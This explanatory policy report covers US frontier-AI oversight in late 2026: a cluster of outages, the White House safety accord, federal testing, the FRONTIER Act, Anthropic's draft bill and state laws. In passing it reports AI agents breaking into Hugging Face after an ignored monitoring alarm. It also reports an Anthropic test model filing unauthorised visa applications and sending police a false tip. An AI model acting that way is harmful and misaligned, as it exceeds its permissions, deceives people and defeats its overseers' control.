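Clayton said the outages were "not an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor" and described them as separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was "98 percent confident" that adversaries were not responsible. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, said that the bureau's cyber teams had worked on the investigations from the first day and had found no sign of malicious activity. He added that they would keep looking until they were "120 percent sure".

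These assurances cover different things. Clayton's statement about a coordinated foreign attack does not rule out a lone criminal, or an AI agent acting on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Raia's denial is broader and probably the most important of the three, because the FBI had examined the incidents for exactly what Raia denied. Mullin's percentage is hard to interpret because he did not explain how he arrived at it.

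Mullin also had a credibility problem because he had earlier suggested on television that AI may have caused the ground stop, citing conversations with technology executives he did not name. Duffy's explanations had varied too. A router fault is an ordinary explanation, but the public had already heard several others. Trump told reporters that he did not "take any responsibility" for the ground stop, according to Tangermann.

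The officials said more about why systems in general were failing than about why these particular ones had failed. At the end of the hearing, the public still did not know what had gone wrong at JPMorgan, how anyone had found the NSA's vulnerability, or why a router in Arkansas had flooded the FAA's network. Bedford explained the router problem two weeks later.

Doubts only roughly followed party lines. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called the timing "too coincidental" and asked Trump and Clayton to appoint a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report by 1 December. But Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems".

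Schumer's suspicion is reasonable, but a rise in the rate of outages could also explain the cluster without an attack or an extraordinary coincidence. If outages this large happen independently and average one a month, the chance of four or more in any given six days is about 1 in 19,000. If they average four a month, the chance is about 1 in 115, which is roughly 160 times as high. This calculation doesn't show whether the rate had actually risen.

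### How AI could cause outages without attacking anything

Clayton told the committee that "the rate of patching, the rate of upgrading of systems, is increasing", and attributed this to advances in computing. Warner had said the day before that AI can find vulnerabilities in enormous numbers of systems very quickly, which puts companies and agencies under pressure to patch them immediately, often all at once. Older systems, Warner said, cannot always handle the pace.

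A bank might normally test a patch on a copy of its system, install it on a few machines, and wait a week before installing it on the rest. But if criminals can use AI to find the flaw the patch fixes, waiting a week is dangerous. The bank may skip some of the tests, and then discover that a 20-year-old payment program depended on the code the patch changed.

Outages can increase because an organisation makes more changes or because each change is riskier. Suppose a large organisation makes 1,000 changes a month, and 1 in 10,000 causes a serious outage. It can expect one serious outage every ten months. If AI leads it to make 5,000 changes a month, it can expect one every two months. If the hurry also doubles the risk of each change, it can expect one a month. Patching more slowly would reduce the outages but leave more known flaws open to attack.

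Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expects businesses to struggle with this as AI keeps finding serious flaws in ageing systems. That seems likely, but it doesn't show that this happened in November, and the evidence varies a great deal between the outages.

| Outage | What people were changing | Evidence that AI-driven patching was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Servers were undergoing planned maintenance | Weak. Microsoft blames a hidden defect and ordinary load |
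| Flights | Technicians were replacing old network equipment | Almost none. The work was part of a long modernisation programme |
| JPMorgan Chase | The bank has not said publicly | Second-hand. Bank executives reportedly told Congress about AI-driven patches |
| NSA | Staff were doing maintenance on PHP | Plausible. The work apparently dealt with a vulnerability, but nobody has said how it came to light |
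| Apple | The company had made an internal update | None, because the purpose of the update is unknown |

The reported remarks of the bank executives and NSA officials come from the *Washington Sun*, whose account Tangermann summarises. They are the best evidence for the link to AI, but anonymous sources relayed them from private conversations. The executives and officials also had some reason to prefer this explanation. An executive whose bank has just had an outage would rather describe a race against AI-armed hackers than admit to a badly tested update.

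The ground stop did the most visible damage, but it supports the theory least. The FAA has made 3,700 conversions from copper to fibre, about 71 percent of the total, and has 1,500 left. According to Burke, Bedford called replacing its routers "ordinary course-of-business stuff". The technicians had also waited more than three weeks after their first failed attempt, which suggests that the work was not an emergency security patch.

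Microsoft's outage does not fit much better. The company insists that AI did not cause it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. If Kelly is right that Microsoft had encountered the bug before, fixing it sooner might have helped customers.

Updates were also breaking important systems well before AI could find flaws as fast as it does now. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Tangermann's publication, Futurism, said in a headline that banks and the NSA had admitted AI "caused" the November outages. That is misleading even if the reported testimony is accurate, because AI would have given people a reason to hurry, but they decided how much testing to skip.

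### Mullin's proposal for advance notice

Mullin told the committee that the administration would hold a call with companies about warning their customers before large upgrades. He said he was not pressuring the industry and hoped better communication would reduce the "tremendous amount of fear" online.

A warning would help customers who can act on it. If a hospital knows that its email provider will work on its servers on Thursday, it can print the week's staff schedule on Wednesday. An administrator can also work out much sooner that an outage probably came from an update rather than an attack.

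But companies often don't know which upgrade is dangerous. If the FAA had warned airlines before each of its 3,700 conversions, the airlines would have learned to ignore the warnings long before the technicians returned to El Dorado. Microsoft's failure also required three conditions that, according to its report, would normally have been harmless together. A notice of planned maintenance would not have mentioned the defect, because Microsoft did not expect the maintenance to trigger it.

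A detailed notice about a security patch could also help attackers find the flaw before it is repaired. Companies could announce the time of an update and the services it might interrupt without describing the vulnerability. Microsoft already releases most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, so customers know when to expect them.

Releasing updates in stages would probably prevent more damage than announcing them. A company that installs an update on 1 percent of its machines can find many faults while the other 99 percent still work. Staging is harder on a network like the FAA's, where one device can disturb all the others. Limiting how many messages any device can send would protect such a network better, as would installing new equipment at night instead of on a Friday afternoon.

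The FAA paused new router installations nationwide as a precaution after the ground stop, Revell (2026) reported on 17 November in *FAA pauses router installations nationwide after tech issue caused Friday's ground stop*. Duffy also nearly doubled his funding request for the agency, to $50 billion, though several important lawmakers doubted that Congress would approve all of it.

### What the California plan would have changed

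None of the main measures in the November report would have prevented these outages. Its standards and verification apply to AI developers, and neither the FAA's contractor nor JPMorgan is one. Microsoft does develop AI, but a verifier testing its models would have had no reason to inspect its email servers. An emergency shutdown order would not have helped, because there was no dangerous model to shut down. California also has no authority to tell the FAA or the NSA how to maintain their networks, so only federal rules could have covered two of the four main failures.

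Incident reporting would not have explained the outages either, because the proposed reports concern the behaviour of AI models, and nobody has found that a model disabled any of these systems. Even if an AI agent wrote a faulty update for JPMorgan, the fault might be an ordinary programming error rather than a loss of control. Bank regulators were in a much better position to find the cause. Since 2022, federal rules have required banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of a serious computer incident, and the regulators gave a failed upgrade as an example. Those notices are generally confidential, so the regulators may know much more than JPMorgan's customers about what happened on 16 November.

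California's plan has a better chance of helping with the rush to patch. Embedded evaluators could measure how much better a new model was at finding software flaws than models already on the market. A state standard could then require the developer to report the flaws the model found to the makers of important software before releasing it. Suppose the model had found 600 flaws in programs that banks use. If criminals got the model on the same day as the banks, the banks would have to deal with all 600 at once. With 12 weeks' notice, software makers could repair 50 a week and test the repairs properly.

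This would add to the measures Newsom's office has listed. It would do nothing about flaws that people find using existing models or models whose weights anyone can download. A limit on recursive self-improvement might slow the arrival of models that are better at finding flaws, but the FAA would still have to replace old copper lines.

The outages do support a broader complaint about oversight. Microsoft took eight days to publish its report, and the FAA took 18 to give a detailed explanation. In the meantime, the public depended on officials who had contradicted each other. The country once had a body for this kind of investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of government and private experts. It had investigated a 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. An independent panel with access to the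 companies' records could have told Congress which outages followed from security patches and whether AI had found the flaws.

But that is an argument for investigating technology failures, and only indirectly for regulating frontier AI. If a legislator cites the ground stop in support of California's plan, opponents can easily reply that a router caused it. The Hugging Face intrusion is much better evidence for Newsom, because AI agents carried it out and their developer noticed too late.

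## What federal oversight existed when Newsom made his case

Newsom's case for a federal template depends on his claim that Washington leaves AI companies to police themselves. The claim was right about the law on 18 November 2026, when no federal statute on frontier AI required a developer to test a model, hire an auditor or report an incident. But the Trump administration had signed a safety accord with six companies and told the whole industry to report incidents. Its agencies could also examine some models before release if the developers agreed, and a bipartisan bill resembling Newsom's plan had been in the House since July.

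### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 11 days after Newsom's executive order. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House now lists xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

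The document is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways.
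2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

OpenAI's trouble in the summer shows the purpose of the layers. In June, a monitoring tool, which belongs to the first layer, flagged a cybersecurity test, but staff let the test continue. A second-layer team might have asked why nobody acted on the alarm, and an outside auditor could have noticed if alarms often went unheeded. The directors would then have heard about it from people who did not run the test.

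Listed companies control their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But federal law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and an executive who knowingly certifies false ones can go to prison. The accord is not backed by any comparable legal requirement or penalty.

Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would therefore face no specified penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, as it has with broken privacy promises. But the accord's promises are so general that a company could usually argue it had kept them.

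Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", so Newsom's description of federal policy is close to the president's own. Not all the signatories thought the accord was sufficient, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

### The October demand for incident reports

On 4 October Trump named the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force to handle AI policy (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

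Their first case came within a week. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

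On 9 October the task force declared that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, a process its leaders said was "not optional." *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

The demand complicates Newsom's claim, since the federal officials who made it plainly did not regard it as voluntary. It is also broader than SB 53 in one respect. Fake visa applications that hurt nobody prompted the demand, but they would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California.

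The demand is weak as a legal duty, however. The task force's statement cites no statute, and Curi and colleagues point out that it does not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. The statement also does not define an incident. If an agent tries to reach the internet and fails, one company might report it that afternoon while another files it as a routine test result, and neither could be sure whether it had complied. The companies still have practical reasons to cooperate, because the officials making the demand help run the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the FTC. That pressure works best on companies that want federal contracts or fear an investigation.

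The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael was to build the system for companies to warn the government of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

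### The deadlines of 3 December

When Newsom spoke in Washington, the accord had been in place for seven weeks without a single date for its commitments. The task force and the six companies agreed on the first ones 15 days later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
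| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The commitments remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the accord as "nonbinding". The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

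The order of the dates is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. That could be useful if the auditor comments on a draft and the company listens. Because the standards are internal, six companies could adopt six different minimums. One might require staff to investigate every alarm about an agent leaving its test environment, while another might require them to investigate only a monthly sample, and both could receive a clean audit. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which could reduce these differences over time.

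The wording on boards is softer still. Each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A large company can arrange a board meeting in eight weeks, so it is hard to see why this is only an aim.

Even so, the accord goes further on auditing than any California law in force, since none requires a developer to hire an auditor. A large developer in San Francisco that signed the accord must therefore publish a safety framework by law, and has voluntarily committed to having someone check its controls. The November report proposes making those checks mandatory too.

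### What federal testing covers, and what the public learns from it

The federal government's main office for testing frontier models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests them under agreements with developers. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a broader arrangement in which developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems for a 30-day review, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order does not let the government approve or block launches.

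Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March, and on 20 March the reviewers find that it can break into a common type of industrial control system. The reviewers can tell the developer, which will probably want to fix the problem, and warn the companies that use the equipment. If the developer still decides to launch on 31 March, the order gives the reviewers no way to stop it. A developer that expected a bad result could also decline the review.

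The review can still do a lot of good. Intelligence agencies know about attacks and weaknesses that no outside evaluator does, and a developer has little reason to launch a product that its own government has shown to be dangerous. But a review before launch would have missed the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

The government has published some test results. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. But no law requires CAISI to publish its findings on a particular model, and security agencies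 have good reasons not to disclose how models break into computer systems, so it is unclear how much the public will ever learn about the 30-day reviews.

When the government publishes only a conclusion, outsiders have little to examine. In the 3 December statement, for instance, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but a bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption would want to know what the government had tested.

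### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of their draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI.

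Much of the bill resembles what SB 53 already requires. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents to an under secretary. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and help enforce the law.

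The penalties are much heavier than California's. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that failed to file a required report for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The bill would also create a federal system of independent verification organizations, the term California uses. The under secretary would license them, and every very large developer would have to undergo their checks. In the June draft of the larger bill, "large" developers had to retain a verifier and the director of CAISI issued the licences, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors may therefore have narrowed the requirement, depending on how the two texts define size.

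The verifiers would check whether each company keeps its promises. They would also judge whether its framework, if followed properly, would be adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation. For example, if a framework promised one test for biological weapons before release and the company ran it, a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could still conclude that one test is not enough.

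The bill lets verifiers work out the details of what counts as "adequate". Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, likes this approach because competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves unreliable. The approach resembles what Newsom had asked about in September, before his agency recommended that the state set minimum standards itself. As with Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, competition could reward lenient verifiers unless officials inspect their work before failures occur.

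The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *HR9925*, a summary by the website PolicyRisk. Anyone who violated such an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison. According to the same summary, the bill would also require annual audits and direct the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

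It is less clear which companies the bill covers. PolicyRisk gives thresholds of $50 million for developers and $5 billion in revenue for very large ones. But a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praises the bill for basing coverage on AI research and development spending, so the $50 million may refer to spending. If so, the bill would cover well-funded laboratories with few customers, as AVERI wants California to do.

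The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it pending before Energy and Commerce in September. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Newsom's complaint about "inaction by Congress" is fair in that Congress has not passed anything, but he gives too little credit to two members who had already drafted much of what he was asking for.

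### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft also relies on independent evaluators, but they would register with the Commerce Department and need no licence. They could accept payment from the developer if it did not depend on the result, and would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

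Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who welcomed California's report a month later, expects evaluators under such a system to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Only Congress could raise the requirements, because the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

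To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that:

- the risk was both foreseeable and imminent;
- it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people; and
- it came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The figures match those in SB 53, but SB 53 does not require a catastrophic risk to be imminent, and that difference could decide many cases. For example, an evaluator might find that a new model gives expert help with making a dangerous virus. The risk is foreseeable because somebody will probably misuse the model eventually. But if no known group is trying to make the virus, the developer could argue that the risk is not imminent and release the model. By the time the government learned of a plot, the plotters might already have what they needed.

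The procedure might also be too slow for a cyberattack. An evaluator who discovered an attack like July's as it began and took the full 72 hours to report it would do so just as the attack ended, before the department had begun its petition.

The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", notes that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make frontier models harder to restrict than they are under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending them over catastrophic risk.

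It is reasonable for Anthropic to want a judge to approve orders suspending models, because an official with a grudge could misuse that power. Hashim says a "capricious" executive branch has targeted the company. The one-sided instruction to the judge is much harder to defend, because it would make even a justified order less likely.

Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he adds that the draft leaves out some measures Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas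 such as slowing the pace of development are so new. Mowshowitz was not reassured, and thinks a company that circulates such a draft has shown which compromises it would accept.

### How the four approaches compare

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding or voluntary? | Voluntary | Binding if passed | Binding if passed | Binding if the legislature adopts it |
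| Who sets standards? | The companies | Congress sets a general goal, and verifiers judge whether a company's framework meets it | Congress alone | The state |
| Who checks? | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee | Federally licensed verifiers | Registered evaluators without a licence | Verifiers approved by the state |
| Incident reporting | The task force separately demands immediate disclosure, with no stated penalty | Mandatory reports to an under secretary | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | More types of incident, within 48 hours for most |
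| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves an imminent catastrophic risk | The state, in an emergency |
| RSI | No specific commitment | Weaker than Anthropic's draft, in Hashim's view | Provisions on automated AI research | Disclosure of automated research and a power to cap RSI |

The FRONTIER Act is closer to California's proposal than to the accord. Both would require outside checks and let an official stop a dangerous model. They differ most on who decides what is safe enough and on RSI, where California would go furthest. Newsom could therefore have presented his plan in Washington as amendments to a Republican's bill. That might have been more persuasive to a Republican administration than an attack on the president's record.

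### The administration's case for voluntary commitments and one national approach

Trump mainly argues that regulation would slow a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. The task force also put American leadership first, but added that innovation would "never be an excuse" for compromising national security or public trust. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, saw the accord as proof that this balance is possible without a law, because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

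The administration has argued for a single national approach since at least December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Its stated reasons were that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states try to regulate beyond their borders. The White House (2026) then proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which has not become law.

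The voluntary approach has the advantage of speed. If the companies keep to the December dates, six of them will have outside auditors about three months after signing, while California will not have to publish its criteria for approving verifiers until May 2027. A voluntary standard is also easier to correct, since the companies can change it at their next meeting without a vote in Congress.

Voluntary commitments are weakest when keeping them would hurt a company's business. Suppose an auditor advises a company to delay a model by two months when a rival is about to launch a better one. The company can overrule the auditor, and the accord doesn't require it to tell anyone outside. Competitors that keep the commitment then lose customers.

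The argument about start-ups is sound for many AI laws but weak against SB 53, which exempts most start-ups. Arguments for a single national approach also don't show that it should be voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would be both national and binding, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of its sponsors, recommends it because it would replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform standards.

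The accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The first audits could help Congress decide when to do so, provided the companies let outsiders read them.

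## Whether California's rules could work as federal law

Much of what Newsom wants is already in bills before Congress, but a California rule can also spread without Congress. For example, the November report's 48-hour deadline for reporting most incidents could become national in four ways:

- Congress could copy it into a federal law that replaces the states' own deadlines.
- Congress could make 48 hours a national minimum, or floor. Illinois could still demand a report within 24 hours.
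- Other state legislatures could pass the same rule.
- Companies could follow it everywhere, because one procedure is easier to run than several.

Newsom asked for the first or, failing that, the second. If Congress copied the plan and barred states from adding to it, California would lose the power to update its own rules.

Companies are already spreading some of California's rules. Axios reported in April that Newsom's order on state purchases of AI might not have strong legal force but would still influence companies, because they all want the state's business. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become the de facto national standard because the state has such a large market and so many AI companies.

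California's publication requirements also benefit people in other states, who can read the safety frameworks that developers publish to comply. But officials in Ohio, for example, don't see the confidential incident reports that developers send to Cal OES, and Ohio cannot penalise a developer for breaking a California rule.

### How Newsom planned for federal standards in 2025

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom wrote that if national standards "maintain or exceed" the law's protections, California would have to align its rules with them so that businesses would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asked the legislature to do this while keeping SB 53's "high bar".

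A floor fits that promise only partly. It protects the high bar but lets every state add requirements, which is how businesses end up with duplicates. Newsom could keep both commitments if California stopped adding rules once Congress had matched its existing ones. But the November report proposes a long list of additions only 14 months after he signed SB 53, which suggests that the state would soon start adding rules again.

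SB 53 already lets Cal OES accept an equivalent federal scheme for incident reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a developer would declare that it was following the federal requirement instead, and breaking that requirement would count as breaking state law. Officials have a lot of discretion over what is equivalent. If Congress allowed 72 hours for reporting but covered many more kinds of incident than California does, officials could reasonably decide either way.

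### What New York and Illinois copied

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to SB 53. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" but consider the convergence more important. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

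| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | The same | The same |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
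| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None | Broader than California's |

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the laws as a set that looks deliberately coordinated, with New York contributing an oversight office and Illinois the audits. Illinois also requires large developers to give employees who raise concerns monthly updates on what happened next, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

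Illinois's audit requirement is the closest existing law to Newsom's verification plan. Mandatory third-party oversight, which his office marked as "new", would be new only to California. Illinois also sets rules for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, whereas California's AB 1405 has auditors report to the company. The Illinois auditor checks once a year whether a developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, but because the company writes that framework, an unambitious one could pass. The November report would add state minimum standards and checks during training.

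From January 2027, a large developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois will have little use for California's 15-day reporting deadline. If it discovers at noon on Monday that its agents have broken into another company, and the incident counts under all three laws, it must tell New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday. It might as well send California the same report then. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline, the report would be due on Wednesday, and the other two states would probably get it early.

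States may still not learn what developers tell officials in other states. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), Narayan proposes sending confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states would then get some of the benefits of a national system without waiting for Congress.

New York and Illinois have shown that other legislatures will copy SB 53, but their laws do not yet provide evidence that it works, because neither has taken effect. Both states copied its disclosure and incident reporting requirements. Neither adopted emergency shutdown authority or a limit on RSI, the boldest parts of Newsom's template, so there is no similar evidence that other legislatures would accept those.

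### Preemption and the fight over state AI laws

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state rules expressly, by naming the subjects on which states may not legislate. Courts can also infer preemption, usually when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline without mentioning the states, a company could satisfy both laws by reporting within 48 hours. A court would probably let California's deadline stand unless it concluded that Congress had wanted a single rule.

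Morrison Foerster expects the states' provisions on equivalent federal rules to make implied preemption less likely. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) finds it unclear whether those provisions will remove the risk.

Republicans in Washington first tried to stop state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt, which failed late that year, would also have overridden most state laws without creating a federal framework, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

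Trump turned to the courts instead. His executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, a group of Justice Department lawyers assigned to challenge state AI laws. (It is separate from the Super Intelligence Force that he created the following October.) The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

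An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that supports free enterprise, acknowledges that only Congress can broadly preempt state laws. The Justice Department's lawyers therefore have to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes Colorado's law, which covers AI far more broadly than SB 53, as the test case.

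No lawsuit against SB 53 itself appears to have been filed by early December 2026, probably in part because the biggest developers have accepted the law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three state laws' shared framework as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) recounts that the administration also became more worried about AI's dangers after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. A state power to switch off a company's main product would give opponents much more reason to sue than a disclosure law does.

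Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws have offered states more in return since 2025. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress seven recommendations, including preemption, according to Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026). The June draft of the Great American AI Act paired a three-year limit on state laws with federal duties much like California's (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them). The draft would still have let states regulate how people use AI.

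According to a document from Representative Lori Trahan's office, quoted by ArcaMax, the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. It would therefore preempt the state laws but replace them with federal rules. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall.

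If a three-year clause of this kind had taken effect when SB 53 did, in January 2026, California could not have changed the law until 2029. Yet the law's compute threshold and its definition of an incident both looked out of date within a year. Congress could have corrected both, but according to the Fortune opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), the dispute over state powers is delaying federal law.

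Federal law on car emissions offers a compromise between a floor and full preemption. Since 1967, it has generally barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but has allowed California to apply for permission to set stricter ones. Other states can choose the federal standard or California's, so carmakers face two sets of rules instead of 50. A similar arrangement for AI would suit California, but it would depend on the federal government's cooperation. In June 2025, Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of California's permissions, and the state sued.

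### Rules that reach beyond California

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify. Perault and Ramaswamy argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that AI bills in California and New York risk violating these limits, because most of the costs fall outside those states. They add that Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to fill the gap. They have an interest in the answer because they work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but courts do recognize the doctrine they rely on.

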